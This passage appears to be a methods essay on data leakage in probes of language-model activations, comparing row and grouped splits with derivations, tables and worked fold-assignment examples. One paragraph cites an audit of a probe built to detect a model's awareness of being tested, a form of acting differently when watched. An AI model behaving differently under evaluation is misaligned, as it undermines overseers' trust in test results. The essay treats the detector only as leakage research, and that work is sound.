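Tong and colleagues' own detector relies mainly on what happens when parts of the question are missing. It works as follows.

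1. Compute how strongly the model prefers the name it chose to the other name.
2. Divide the question into two-word spans, blank out each span in turn, and record how the preference changes.
3. Delete the span with the largest effect and repeat step 2 on the shortened question.
4. Train a logistic regression on 47 numbers from these steps and 80 numbers that summarise the activations.

The idea is that a misleading phrase often causes a wrong answer, so removing the phrase should move the model towards the right name. If the original answer was correct, removing the most important phrase should mostly leave the model undecided.

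### The scores under both splits

The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation that keeps all of a person's questions in the same fold. The row-split scores come from randomly splitting the questions into training and test sets. The table gives the AUROC for both detectors.

| Questions | Model | MLP, grouped | MLP, row split | Perturbation, grouped | Perturbation, row split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
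| Probe-known | Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Probe-known | Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Probe-known | Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
| All | Llama | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| All | Mistral | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| All | Qwen | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.768 |

The row split raised the MLP's score by 0.14 to 0.22, but the perturbation detector's by only 0.01 to 0.05. It also changed which detector looked better. On Mistral's probe-known questions, the MLP was ahead by 0.021 with the row split and behind by 0.143 with the grouped split.

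The perturbation detector may have gained little on Llama because its inputs make people harder to recognise. Many of them measure changes in the model's preference, and the rest are compressed summaries of activations. The logistic regression also has a fairly strong penalty (C = 0.03). This explanation is more likely than a ceiling effect from scores already above 0.9, because on the full dataset the detector's grouped scores were between 0.72 and 0.80 and it still gained no more than 0.05.

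The two splits differ in more than the grouping. The grouped five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the questions, while the MLP's row split uses 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The smaller training share should lower the row-split score, so it can't explain the gain. Tong and colleagues point out that the evaluation also changed from cross-validation to single test sets, which is harder to rule out as an explanation. For instance, if they pooled the scores from all five folds before computing the AUROC, differences in scale between the five trained networks would have lowered the grouped score somewhat. However, the perturbation detector went through the same change and gained far less. Running the MLP in ordinary five-fold cross-validation as well would have isolated the effect of grouping.

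In their audit, Tong and colleagues did not try the row split on two versions of their detector that need less compute and use attention or gradients to decide which spans to blank out. They write that the audit was incomplete for Mistral and Qwen, but their table includes both models. They also give the MLP's grouped scores on Llama as 0.730 and 0.646 in the text, but as 0.765 and 0.626 in the table. The figures in the text may belong to a linear version, since Tong and colleagues call this baseline a linear probe elsewhere in the paper.

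These problems make the individual numbers less certain, but the gap is large in all six rows. Separate row-split runs on all the questions gave the MLP 0.818, 0.796 and 0.754 for the three models, within 0.03 of the scores in the table. The grouped scores also agree better than the row-split scores do with a test on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Detectors of the Aiersilan type trained on Llama's answers about scientists scored between 0.60 and 0.78 on that test, depending on the version of the experiment.

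### How a linear probe recognises groups

It would be easy to blame the million weights of the MLP and conclude that a linear probe is safe. An idealised example shows why that would be wrong, even for the difference-of-means probe. Suppose that the activations contain no information about any concept, and that the training data consist of G groups of equal size with these properties:

- Each group g has its own vector u_g, which points in a random direction in d dimensions. All these vectors have about the same length, |u|.
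- Each activation in the group is u_g plus a little noise.
- Each group has a label ỹ_g of +1 or −1, chosen at random, and all its rows share that label.

Half of the groups are positive and half negative. Ignoring the noise, half the difference between the class means is

w = (1/G) Σ_g ỹ_g u_g.

(Halving the difference changes no predictions, and the midpoint threshold is close to zero.) The probe's direction therefore contains every training group's vector, multiplied by that group's label.

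Now take a new row from a group k that was in the training set. Its score is

w·u_k = ỹ_k|u|²/G + (1/G) Σ_{g≠k} ỹ_g(u_g·u_k).

The first term comes from the row's own group and always has the correct sign. The second is interference from all the other groups. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about ±1/√d, so each product u_g·u_k is about ±|u|²/√d. The signs are random, so the sum of G such products grows only as √G. After dividing by G, the interference is about |u|²/√(Gd).

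The row's own term is therefore √(d/G) times the typical size of the interference. The interference is roughly normally distributed, so the probe classifies new rows from known groups with an accuracy of about

Φ(√(d/G)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a row from a new group, the first term is missing and only the interference remains. The accuracy is then 0.5.

With d = 4,096 and G = 400, √(d/G) is 3.2 and the accuracy on known groups is about 0.999. A probe that has learned only each group's label would therefore score almost perfectly on a row split.

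Real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. If λⱼ is the variance of the group vectors along their j-th principal direction, the formula needs the effective dimension

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

in place of d. This equals d if all the variances are the same, and 100 if the vectors vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others. The next table shows the accuracy on known groups for several cases.

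| Effective dimension | 40 groups | 400 groups | 4,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.844 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.691 |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.691 | 0.563 |

Even with an effective dimension of 100 and 400 groups, the probe classifies about 69% of rows correctly when there is no concept to read. Its AUROC is Φ(√(2d/G)), or about 0.76, which many readers would mistake for a weak but real signal.

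The number of rows per group doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more questions about the same 400 people would not reduce the leakage, but adding new people would. More rows per group only average out the noise. If the noise has the same length as u and each group has three training rows, the accuracy at d = 4,096 and G = 400 falls only from 0.999 to about 0.975.

### When only some of a group's rows share a label

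In ScientistQA, the label is whether the model answered correctly, which can vary between questions about the same person. Recognising the person still helps a probe predict the label if the model tends to be right about some scientists and wrong about others. This is plausible because the model has learned more about some people than others, or because it may favour certain names.

The example extends easily to this case. Let a be the share of rows in each group that have the group's more common label, and let A = Φ(√(d/G)). Every group's contribution to w shrinks by the same factor, 2a − 1, so the own term and the interference keep their ratio. The probe then predicts the group's common label with accuracy A, and its accuracy on rows is

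aA + (1 − a)(1 − A).

If four fifths of each group's rows share a label, this gives 0.80 for A = 0.999 and 0.61 for A = 0.69. The possible inflation therefore depends on how much the labels agree within groups. (If every group has equally many positive and negative rows, knowing the group is no help, and leakage can even lower the score.)

Before training any probe, an experimenter can predict each test row's label from the most common label of its group in the training set. If these predictions are much better than chance, a probe could score well on a row split by recognising groups, although this check doesn't show whether it does.

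### Why more flexible probes may gain more

Unlike the difference-of-means probe, logistic regression can reduce the interference between groups. If there are at least as many dimensions as groups, it can usually put every training group on the correct side, just as it can with individual rows. With 400 groups in 4,096 dimensions and a weak penalty, it could recognise every group, even when an effective dimension of 100 limits the difference of means to 0.69. How well it did on new rows would depend on the noise, since it may have to rely on directions in which the groups differ very little. A strong penalty makes it more like the difference of means.

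Marks and Tegmark's corrected mean difference can have a similar effect. In this example, the covariance within each class comes almost entirely from differences between groups. The correction multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of this covariance, which gives low-variance directions more weight and so raises the effective dimension.

A neural network probe can learn a label for each group even when there are more groups than dimensions, because it can assign a label to a small region around each group's vector. Hewitt and Liang's control task tests this ability directly by giving each word a random label, so that each word is in effect a group. Adding a hidden layer greatly raised the probe's accuracy on this task.

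ScientistQA is less informative on this point because the audit compares the MLP only with the perturbation detector, which differs in both inputs and classifier. A linear probe on the same activations, under both splits, would have shown how much of the MLP's gain depended on its hidden layers.

In Aiersilan's own experiments, linear and MLP probes differed by at most 0.01 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Those datasets pair a true and a false answer to the same prompt, so a probe gains nothing by recognising the prompt. The results therefore don't show whether the more flexible MLP would gain more than a linear probe from recognising groups whose examples share a label.

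Another experiment by Tong and colleagues suggests that the MLP missed information that would have worked for new people. They trained their strongly penalised logistic regression on compressed activations alone, without blanking out any part of the question. With questions grouped by person, it reached an AUROC of 0.894 for Llama, 0.807 for Mistral and 0.762 for Qwen, compared with 0.765, 0.681 and 0.713 for the MLP. The logistic regression was also given the activations for the name the model had rejected, so the comparison doesn't prove that the simpler classifier was the reason for the higher scores. But it shows that a low grouped score for one probe is not a limit on what the activations contain.

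### Lexical memorisation

Researchers studying word meanings had already run into the same problem, which Levy and colleagues described in 2015 in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* The task was to decide from the vectors of two words whether one is a broader term, or hypernym, for the other, as "animal" is for "dog". Each word had one fixed vector rather than activations from a language model, but the classifiers worked in the same way as probes.

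Levy and colleagues found that the classifiers mostly learned a property of one word instead of a relation between two, which they called lexical memorisation. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of word pairs with graded ratings, illustrates this with the pairs dog–animal, cow–animal and cat–animal. If all three are positive in training, a classifier may learn that "animal" is a typical hypernym and accept any new pair that ends in "animal". The pairs that contain "animal" form a group with a shared label, like the groups in the example above.

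A linear classifier on the two vectors x and y can't learn the relation in general, whatever the split. Its score is a·x + b·y, the sum of one score for each word. If it accepts both dog–animal and rose–flower, both pairs score above the threshold t, and their scores add up to more than 2t. The pairs dog–flower and rose–animal contain the same four words in the same positions, so their scores have the same sum, and at least one of these false pairs must also score above t. The same argument applies to a linear classifier on the difference y − x.

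Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words, to stop memorised words from raising the score. This is a grouped split, but each row belongs to two groups, one for each word. Pairs with one word in the training set and the other in the test set must be discarded, which can remove a large part of the data. The same problem arises with questions about two scientists.

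A lexical split doesn't ensure that the classifier has learned the relation. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) trained classifiers on the differences between word vectors, with separate vocabularies for training and testing, then added random word pairs to the test set. The standard classifier's precision (the share of accepted pairs that are correct) fell rapidly as more random pairs were added. Some fall is inevitable because any added pair might be wrongly accepted, but a classifier that had learned the relation should reject nearly all of them.

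Later results were also less clear-cut than those of Levy and colleagues. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) repeated its experiments with a lexical split and found no dramatic drop in the performance of supervised methods. It suggests that these methods learn which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms. For example, one dataset has "device" in its training set and "appliance", which has a similar meaning, in its test set.

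Suppose, in the idealised example, that a new group's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with that of a training group with the same label. The new row then gets half of the own term, and with d = 4,096 and G = 400 the accuracy is about Φ(1.6) = 0.945 instead of 0.5. Similarity between different words can therefore still raise accuracy when the split keeps exact words apart.

There is also a case for the row split. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) argue that in practice a classifier will often have seen one or both words of a new pair in training, so how often a word acts as a hypernym is useful information and fair to use. They report results for both splits. They also noticed that sharing words between the training and validation sets favours settings that memorise, and that these settings do worse on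 a test set with new words.

By the same reasoning, 0.904 might be a fair estimate for a detector that only handles questions about a fixed list of scientists. But Tong and colleagues wanted to know whether the detectors had learned a general sign of a wrong answer, so they rightly used the grouped scores for their main claims.

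## Pairs with opposite labels and scores that leakage lowers

Leakage can also lower a score, sometimes to far below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports a case in NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with supporting passages. Each example has a conflict version and a no-conflict version. In the conflict version, a wrong answer of the same type replaces the right one in the passage, so the passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

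Yen trained a logistic regression at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell the two versions apart, using 852 activations from the last token of the prompt. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a row split and 0.56 with both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

A probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.244 means the probe had learned something that made it wrong most of the time. The two versions of an example have nearly the same text but opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that recognises the example will give the test row its partner's label, which is always wrong.

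Reversing the predictions would raise the score from 0.244 to 0.756 on this test set, but the improvement would not carry over to new examples, because they have no partners in the training set.

### 400 pairs and no concept

The earlier derivation for the difference-of-means probe needs only a small change to cover this case. Suppose again that the activations contain no information about any concept. There are now 400 pairs, and both rows of pair k have the activation u_k, a random direction in d = 4,096 dimensions, plus a little noise. One row is positive and the other negative. An 80/20 row split puts 640 rows in the training set and 160 in the test set. On average, the pairs fall as follows:

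- 256 pairs are wholly in the training set.
- 128 pairs are divided between the two sets.
- 16 pairs are wholly in the test set.

A pair that is wholly in the training set adds u_k to both class sums, so it cancels out of the difference between the means. Only the divided pairs remain:

w ≈ (1/320) Σ ỹ_k u_k,

where ỹ_k is the label of the pair's training row, and 320 is the number of training rows in each class. The test row of a divided pair has the label −ỹ_k, but its score is

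w·u_k ≈ ỹ_k|u|²/320 + interference from the other 127 divided pairs.

The pair's own term is about √(4,096/128) ≈ 5.7 times the typical size of the interference, so the probe misclassifies nearly all 128 of these test rows. The other 32 test rows form 16 pairs that are wholly in the test set. The two rows in each pair get almost the same score but have opposite labels, so the probe gets about one of them right. Its accuracy is about 16/160 = 0.10, compared with 0.5 for a grouped split.

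If a share p of the rows is in the training set, the accuracy is about (1 − p)/2. It falls from 0.25 with half of the rows in training to 0.05 with 90%, although more training data would normally raise it. A lower effective dimension weakens the effect. With an effective dimension of 100, the interference causes the probe to classify about 19% of the rows from divided pairs correctly, and the accuracy is about 0.25.

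### Why a row split also spoils the choice of layer

The accuracy a layer loses under a row split depends on how strongly its activations identify the pair compared with how strongly they encode the concept. This loss can differ between layers, so a row split can rank them incorrectly.

To see this, let the label move each activation a distance c along a fixed direction v of length 1. The positive row of pair k is now u_k + cv and the negative row is u_k − cv, which adds 2cv to the difference between the means. For a test row from a divided pair, the average score in the correct direction is

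2c² − |u|²/320.

The 2c² term comes from the concept, and the other comes from the partner in the training set. The partner's term outweighs the concept's if c is less than about 4% of |u|.

The next table compares two invented layers with c = 0.03. In layer A, the two rows of a pair share a random vector of length 1. In layer B, each row has its own random vector of length 1, so the activations don't identify the pair.

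| Invented layer | Accuracy, grouped split | Accuracy, row split |
|---|---|---|
| A: the rows of a pair share a vector | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| B: each row has its own vector | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Layer A is the better choice for new pairs. With a grouped split, every training pair is complete, so the shared vectors cancel and the mean difference points along v. Someone who used a row split would choose layer B.

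Yen concludes that held-out accuracy under a leaky split can't be used to choose a layer. In this experiment, however, the leak may not have changed the choice. Layer 20 came first under the row split, and its accuracy averaged 0.88 over 20 splits by example, about the same as the best layer's. The concept was presumably strong enough at layer 20 to outweigh the effect of the opposite-label partners, but only the split by example could show this.

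Correcting the split did not settle which layer to use, because Yen wanted to use the probe on a different task. In that task, the model had to break biographies into separate claims, and some biographies contained a deliberately altered year. The probe's scores separated claims in which the model restored the true year from claims that copied the altered one with an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, although accuracy on NQ-Swap at layer 28 was only 0.82. The 0.98 should be interpreted with caution, because 95% of random directions at layer 28 scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims.

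Opposite labels can also lead a search for the penalty λ to select one that is too strong, whereas shared labels tend to lead it to select one that is too weak. When labels are opposite, memorising pairs lowers validation accuracy, so the search tends to select a penalty strong enough to prevent this, even if a weaker one would work better on new pairs.

### CounterFact and Cities with a grouped split

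Opposite labels may also explain why scores rose when Gao and colleagues repeated part of their estimator comparison with a grouped split. They reran tuned ridge, xRFM and GCS on CounterFact and Cities, keeping all statements about the same subject or city in one set. They used the same six models and the same validation and test shares as before, but applied the shares to groups.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the models. The row-split figures are averages of the results that Gao and colleagues report for each model.

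| Dataset | Estimator | All layers, row split | All layers, grouped | Best layer, row split | Best layer, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Tuned ridge | 75.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| CounterFact | xRFM | 73.8 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| CounterFact | GCS | 71.7 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Cities | Tuned ridge | 92.3 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Cities | xRFM | 94.7 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
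| Cities | GCS | 89.7 | 89.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

On CounterFact, ridge's lead over xRFM at the best layer fell from 1.94 points with the row split to 0.01 with the grouped split (95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.61). The row split had inflated ridge's lead on this dataset by lowering xRFM's score.

Gao and colleagues don't explain why the scores rose, but pairs with opposite labels may be the reason. In Marks and Tegmark's Cities dataset, each city has one true and one false statement, and their version of CounterFact includes a true and a false version of each statement. Gao and colleagues cite other papers as the sources of their data, so this explanation assumes that their copies have the same structure.

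In the example above, a partner hurts most where the concept is weak, and the results fit that pattern. On CounterFact, xRFM's average over layers rose by 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, which had the lowest row-split score, and by 2.8 for Llama-3.1-70B, which had the highest. The gains were smaller at the best layer than on average over layers. A ceiling on accuracy could produce both differences, but it would not explain why the scores rose at all.

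GCS relies on averaging, so a single partner has little influence on it, and its score barely changed. xRFM is nonlinear and can fit the area around a single training row. It gained the most of the estimators on CounterFact, even though it had fewer partners in its training data under the row split, because its final fit, unlike ridge's, left out the validation rows. Leakage may therefore lower the scores of flexible probes the most when related rows have opposite labels, just as it may raise them the most when the labels agree.

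The grouped test did not include logistic regression with the default penalty. On CounterFact, tuning the penalty raised accuracy by about 4 points with a row split. Some of this gain may have come from stronger penalties making the probe less sensitive to partners. If so, tuning would help less with a grouped split.

### When gains and losses cancel

Some datasets contain both pairs with equal labels and pairs with opposite labels. Suppose that half of the 400 invented pairs are of each kind, and the activations again contain no concept. Under the row split, the probe gives nearly every test row from a divided pair its partner's label. These predictions are right for pairs with equal labels and wrong for pairs with opposite labels, so overall accuracy is about 0.5. A grouped split also gives 0.5. Comparing the two scores would suggest no leakage, although the partner determined the prediction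 for 80% of the test rows.

Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, measured this kind of cancellation in dialogue prediction. Their classifiers took text as input, not activations, but the split causes the same problem. The task is to predict the type of the next utterance, such as a question or a confirmation, from the five utterances before it. Consecutive examples from a dialogue share much of their text, so if the preceding example is in the training set, a classifier can copy its label. The copied label is right when the type stays the same (a continuation) and wrong when it changes (a transition).

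If π is the share of continuations, and Δ_C and Δ_T are the effects of the leakage on continuations and transitions, the effect on the average score is

Δ = πΔ_C + (1 − π)Δ_T.

The official splits of the three collections in the study keep each dialogue or meeting whole, so Amini and colleagues introduced the leakage deliberately. In a randomised experiment on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, they varied whether the preceding example was in the training set of a word-based classifier. They scored the classifier by the log probability it gave the correct type. Including the preceding example raised this score by 0.221 on continuations and lowered it by 0.072 on transitions. Continuations make up 23.2% of the examples, so the two effects almost cancel in the weighted average, 0.232 × 0.221 − 0.768 × 0.072 ≈ −0.004.

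An ordinary row split also lets the classifier train on other examples from the dialogues it is tested on. Compared with a grouped split, the row split lowered the average score on two collections and raised it on AMI. In all three collections, the scores for continuations and transitions moved in opposite directions.

Language models can behave in a similar way when their prompt contains labelled examples. Amini and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the four examples most similar to each test case. In their first sample from AMI, the model wrongly repeated the previous type on 10% of transitions. Allowing earlier examples from the same meeting raised this share to 34%, but it raised average accuracy over two samples by only 0.036.

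Amini and colleagues also tested a check that needs only the results of a row split. It compares test examples whose predecessor was in the training set with those whose predecessor was not, separately for continuations and transitions. For continuations in AMI, the gap was 0.225, close to the 0.221 from the randomised experiment. The two figures were further apart on STAR, a collection of task-oriented dialogues, where the check gave 0.090 and the experiment gave 0.129.

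The same check would work for paired probing data. An experimenter could compare accuracy on test rows with and without a partner in the training set, separately for pairs with equal labels and pairs with opposite labels. In the example with 400 pairs with opposite labels, accuracy would be about 0 for rows with a partner and 0.5 for rows without one. Gao and colleagues could use this check to test whether opposite labels explain their results.

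*PRISM* (2026) shows why a stable average can be hard to interpret. It audits a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained on a model's reasoning to detect awareness of being tested. Their released code splits the real and hypothetical versions of each prompt independently, so 676 of the 1,370 test rows have their partner in the training set. A baseline that used only the words in the reasoning scored 96.5% on a reconstruction of this split and 96.0% on a split that removed duplicates and kept partners together.

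The small change shows that leakage doesn't explain the baseline's high accuracy. Leakage could have affected the probe differently, because activations may identify a prompt in ways that word counts don't. *PRISM* warns that dividing partners between the training and test sets would inflate a probe's score, but this requires most partners to have the same label. If most had opposite labels, the score would tend to fall.

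### Other causes of scores below chance

A score can fall below chance even if no two rows are related. Take a balanced set of m rows with labels of +1 and −1, and remove a row with the label ỹ. The labels of the remaining rows then average

−ỹ/(m − 1).

For a pair, m is 2 and the average is −ỹ, the partner's label. For ten statements about the same country, five of them true, the average is −ỹ/9, so a probe that relies on the country is biased slightly towards the wrong answer. The set can also be the whole dataset, in which case removing a test row shifts the balance of the training labels towards the opposite label, whatever the row contains.

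The effect is most extreme in leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all rows but one, tests on that row, and repeats this for every row. With 50 positive and 50 negative rows, the training set is 49/99 = 49.5% positive when a positive row is held out and 50/99 = 50.5% positive when a negative row is held out. If a probe ignores the activations and always outputs the share of positives in its training set, every positive row gets a lower score than every negative row, so the AUROC over all 100 scores is 0. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) gives the general formula and shows that the held-out label and the average training label have a correlation of exactly −1.

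This can't explain Yen's result at layer 8. With 852 balanced rows and a random 80/20 split, always predicting the more common training label gives an average accuracy of about 0.47, far above 0.244.

Stratification fixes the shift in balance by giving every training set the same class proportions. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* found a mean AUROC of 0.50 with balanced classes and one row of each class held out at a time. With five rows held out from balanced data, exact stratification is impossible, and the AUROC stayed below 0.45. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* described the same problem in 2007. It notes that computing the AUROC for each fold and averaging the results also avoids the bias, because scores from different training sets are never ranked together.

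For pairs with opposite labels, holding out whole pairs solves both problems, since each pair contains one row of each class. To find out which problem a row split has, an experimenter can shuffle the labels across all rows and retrain the probe several times. Shuffling breaks the link between partners' labels but keeps the number of positives the same. If the average score stays below chance, the balance of the training labels is the likely cause. If it returns to about 0.5, the original score probably depended on related rows.

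A probe can also score below chance on a different dataset without any leakage, because a cue may correlate with the label in opposite directions in different datasets. Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France" with negated ones such as "The city of Lyon is not in France". In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, so a probe trained on the plain statements at those layers would tend to get the negated ones wrong. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these layers represent something like a close association between the city and the country, which goes with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

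An arbitrary direction can also score far below 0.5 by chance on a small, structured test set. When Yen used the NQ-Swap probe to separate claims that contradicted a biography from legitimate ones, the AUROC was 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. Both scores were within the range for random directions, so they are not evidence that the probe found a reversed version of the concept.

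## Building and checking a grouped split for word forms and duplicates

A grouped split keeps related rows on the same side, so it needs a rule for deciding which rows are related. A simple rule can miss that "dog" and "Dog" are forms of the same word, because they are different tokens, or that two different texts can produce almost the same activation. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same probing experiment with and without a rule for word forms, which shows how to build such a split and how much it can affect the results.

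### Word forms in the output matrix

A language model's output matrix has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model scores each token by multiplying its final activation by that token's row. He et al. studied when these rows come to reflect word meaning by probing the output matrix of Pythia-160M, a small open model, at 32 checkpoints (copies saved during training). Their probe reads weights rather than activations, but related rows can leak between the training and test sets in the same way.

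The labels come from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broad categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals.

1. Assign a word to a category if at least 60% of its entries in WordNet belong there.
2. List five written forms of the word: lower case and capitalised, each with and without a space in front, and all capitals. Keep the forms that are single tokens, except lower-case forms without a space, which are often fragments of longer words.
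3. For each of the 35 categories with at least 20 such tokens, label these tokens positive and the rest of the vocabulary negative.
4. Train a logistic regression on two-thirds of the tokens, giving both classes equal total weight, and compute its balanced accuracy on the other third.

With a row split, 1,199 of the 3,249 positive test tokens (37%) had another form of the same word in the training set. The tokens were then grouped by their text in lower case without spaces, so "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" all had the key "dog".

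| Pythia-160M | Row split | Grouped by word |
|---|---|---|
| Median balanced accuracy before training | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Median balanced accuracy at the final checkpoint | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Categories decodable by step 1,000 of 143,000 | 35 | 34 |
| Median step at which a category becomes decodable | 256 | 256 |

Here a category counts as decodable once its accuracy stays at or above 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. Grouping lowered the final accuracy but did not change the main finding that the categories appear very early in training. In the larger Pythia-1B, the final median accuracy fell by 0.060.

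The row split was the same at every checkpoint, so the overlap was always 37%. But with four other random seeds, the median difference between the two splits grew from at most 0.005 at steps 256 and 512 to about 0.04 at the end of training. Presumably the rows for different forms of a word become similar only later in training. Counting related rows across a split therefore shows only how much could leak.

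The category noun.relation had 24 tokens from only 14 words. Once He and colleagues grouped the tokens, its balanced accuracy was 0.500 at every checkpoint. They conclude that its score under the row split came from different forms of the same words. The output matrix may still contain the category, because a grouped training set includes only about nine of its words. A score of exactly 0.500 probably also means that the probe rejected every positive test token, which can happen even if those tokens score higher than most others.

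The key still separates some related tokens, such as "dog" and "dogs". WordNet lists words in their base form, so "dogs" would normally be a negative example for the animal category, and a probe that classified it as an animal would be marked wrong. A few such errors hardly change the score when the negatives are a whole vocabulary, but they could matter in a smaller dataset.

### From keys to folds

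The procedure generalises to any set of keys, where a key is a property that related rows share.

1. Choose the keys. Candidates are the word, person, question, source document and template, plus an identifier for duplicates.
2. Link any two rows that share a value of any key. Each connected set of rows becomes one group.
3. Assign whole groups to folds so that each fold has a similar share of each label.
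4. Group the rows again in the inner loop that chooses the layer and penalty.

The next table applies the first two steps to ten invented rows. Each row is the activation at one word in a sentence, and the label is whether the word names an animal. The keys are the lowercased word and the sentence, since activations from the same sentence share context.

| Row | Word | Sentence | Label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
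| 1 | dog | 1 | animal | A |
| 2 | Dog | 2 | animal | A |
| 3 | chair | 2 | other | A |
| 4 | horse | 1 | animal | A |
| 5 | lamp | 3 | other | B |
| 6 | Lamp | 4 | other | B |
| 7 | table | 5 | other | C |
| 8 | Table | 6 | other | C |
| 9 | cat | 7 | animal | D |
| 10 | Cat | 8 | animal | D |

Rows 3 and 4 share neither a word nor a sentence, but they belong to the same group because a chain connects them. "Horse" shares a sentence with "dog", "dog" is the same word as "Dog", and "Dog" shares a sentence with "chair". Grouping by word alone could have put "Dog" and "chair" on different sides of the split.

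For the third step, He and colleagues used scikit-learn's StratifiedGroupKFold. It starts with the groups whose labels are most lopsided and places each group in the fold that gives the best balance so far. It measures imbalance by computing each fold's share of all animal rows and taking the standard deviation of these shares. It does the same for the other label and averages the two results. All four groups here are equally lopsided, so it takes them in order. With two folds, the calculation goes as follows.

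| Group | Animal rows | Other rows | Imbalance if placed in fold 1 | Imbalance if placed in fold 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | fold 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | fold 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | fold 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | fold 2 |

Fold 1 has three rows of each label and fold 2 has two of each. Real data rarely divide this evenly, because the method never moves a group after placing it. Counting the labels and groups in each fold before training is worthwhile, because AUROC is undefined for a fold with only one label.

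### Choosing the layer and penalty without leaking

Nested cross-validation chooses the layer and penalty on inner folds, refits the probe with those settings, and uses each outer fold only for the final score. With grouped data, the inner folds must be grouped by the same keys as the outer ones. Scikit-learn's search tool, GridSearchCV, splits by row when the user specifies only a number of folds, so the user has to pass it a grouped splitter and the group labels.

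He and colleagues used one outer test set and three inner folds, and chose C from 0.1, 1 and 10. That takes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 fits for each category and checkpoint, the same number as with a row split. Grouping mainly adds the work of finding good keys.

### When merging leaves one giant group

He and colleagues also probed activations from prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" to predict whether the first number was greater. For Pythia-6.9B, they kept both orders of a number pair in the same fold, but each number could still appear in other pairs in other folds. On the untrained model, the probe was 86% accurate. An untrained model has not learned to compare numbers, so He and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a value for each number from its token. It could learn, for example, that 97 is usually the greater number and 5 usually the smaller. Probing an untrained model is a useful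 way to find a missing grouping key, provided the label should not be readable from the prompt's tokens.

Adding each number as a key would almost certainly link all the rows into a single group. The dataset has 1,000 pairs drawn from the 98 numbers between 2 and 99, so each number appears in about 20 pairs. When rows link N values in random pairs, a giant group starts to form once there are more than about N/2 pairs, which is 49 here.

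An experimenter in this situation has several options.

- Delete a few linking rows. In the table of ten words, deleting row 2 would separate "chair" from "dog" and "horse". This works if the groups are mostly separate and a few rows join them.
- Drop a key that gives away little about the label. The most common training label for each value of the key is a quick guide to how much it gives away. The score then no longer supports a claim about new values of that key.
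- Divide the values instead of the rows, as in the lexical split for word pairs. With 78 numbers for training and 20 for testing, about 632 of the 1,000 pairs remain for training and 40 for testing. The other 328 mix the two sets and are lost.
- Run a separate grouped split for each key. Each score then covers new values of one key, while the values of the others may be familiar.

To test whether a probe reads a relation between two things, such as two numbers or two names, I would usually divide the values between training and testing. If a share p of the values goes to training, only p² + (1 − p)² of the pairs can be used, including just (1 − p)² for testing. Repeating the division with different values and averaging the scores makes better use of a small dataset, although the repeats aren't independent.

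### Identical activations

Rows can also be duplicates without sharing any recorded key. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports such duplicates in a control experiment. The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. It then trained a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart.

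A probe might separate the two copies only because fine-tuning leaves some trace, regardless of the answers. The control therefore used two copies fine-tuned on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. In ordinary cross-validation, the probe separated these copies with an AUROC suspiciously close to 1.

Zolfaghari found bit-for-bit identical activation vectors in the training and test folds. Each vector was an average over a response's tokens, and short or formulaic responses can give the same average. A probe can then match a test vector to its copy in the training set, which raises the score when both copies come from the same model and so have the same label.

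Zolfaghari fixed the leak by giving each cluster of duplicates an identifier and keeping each cluster on one side of the split. The AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five model architectures. Zolfaghari reports no scores from before the correction, so the size of the leak is unknown, but it can't have been the main reason for the high AUROC. Fine-tuning apparently does leave a strong trace of its own, which would have been hard to know from the first run because of the duplicates.

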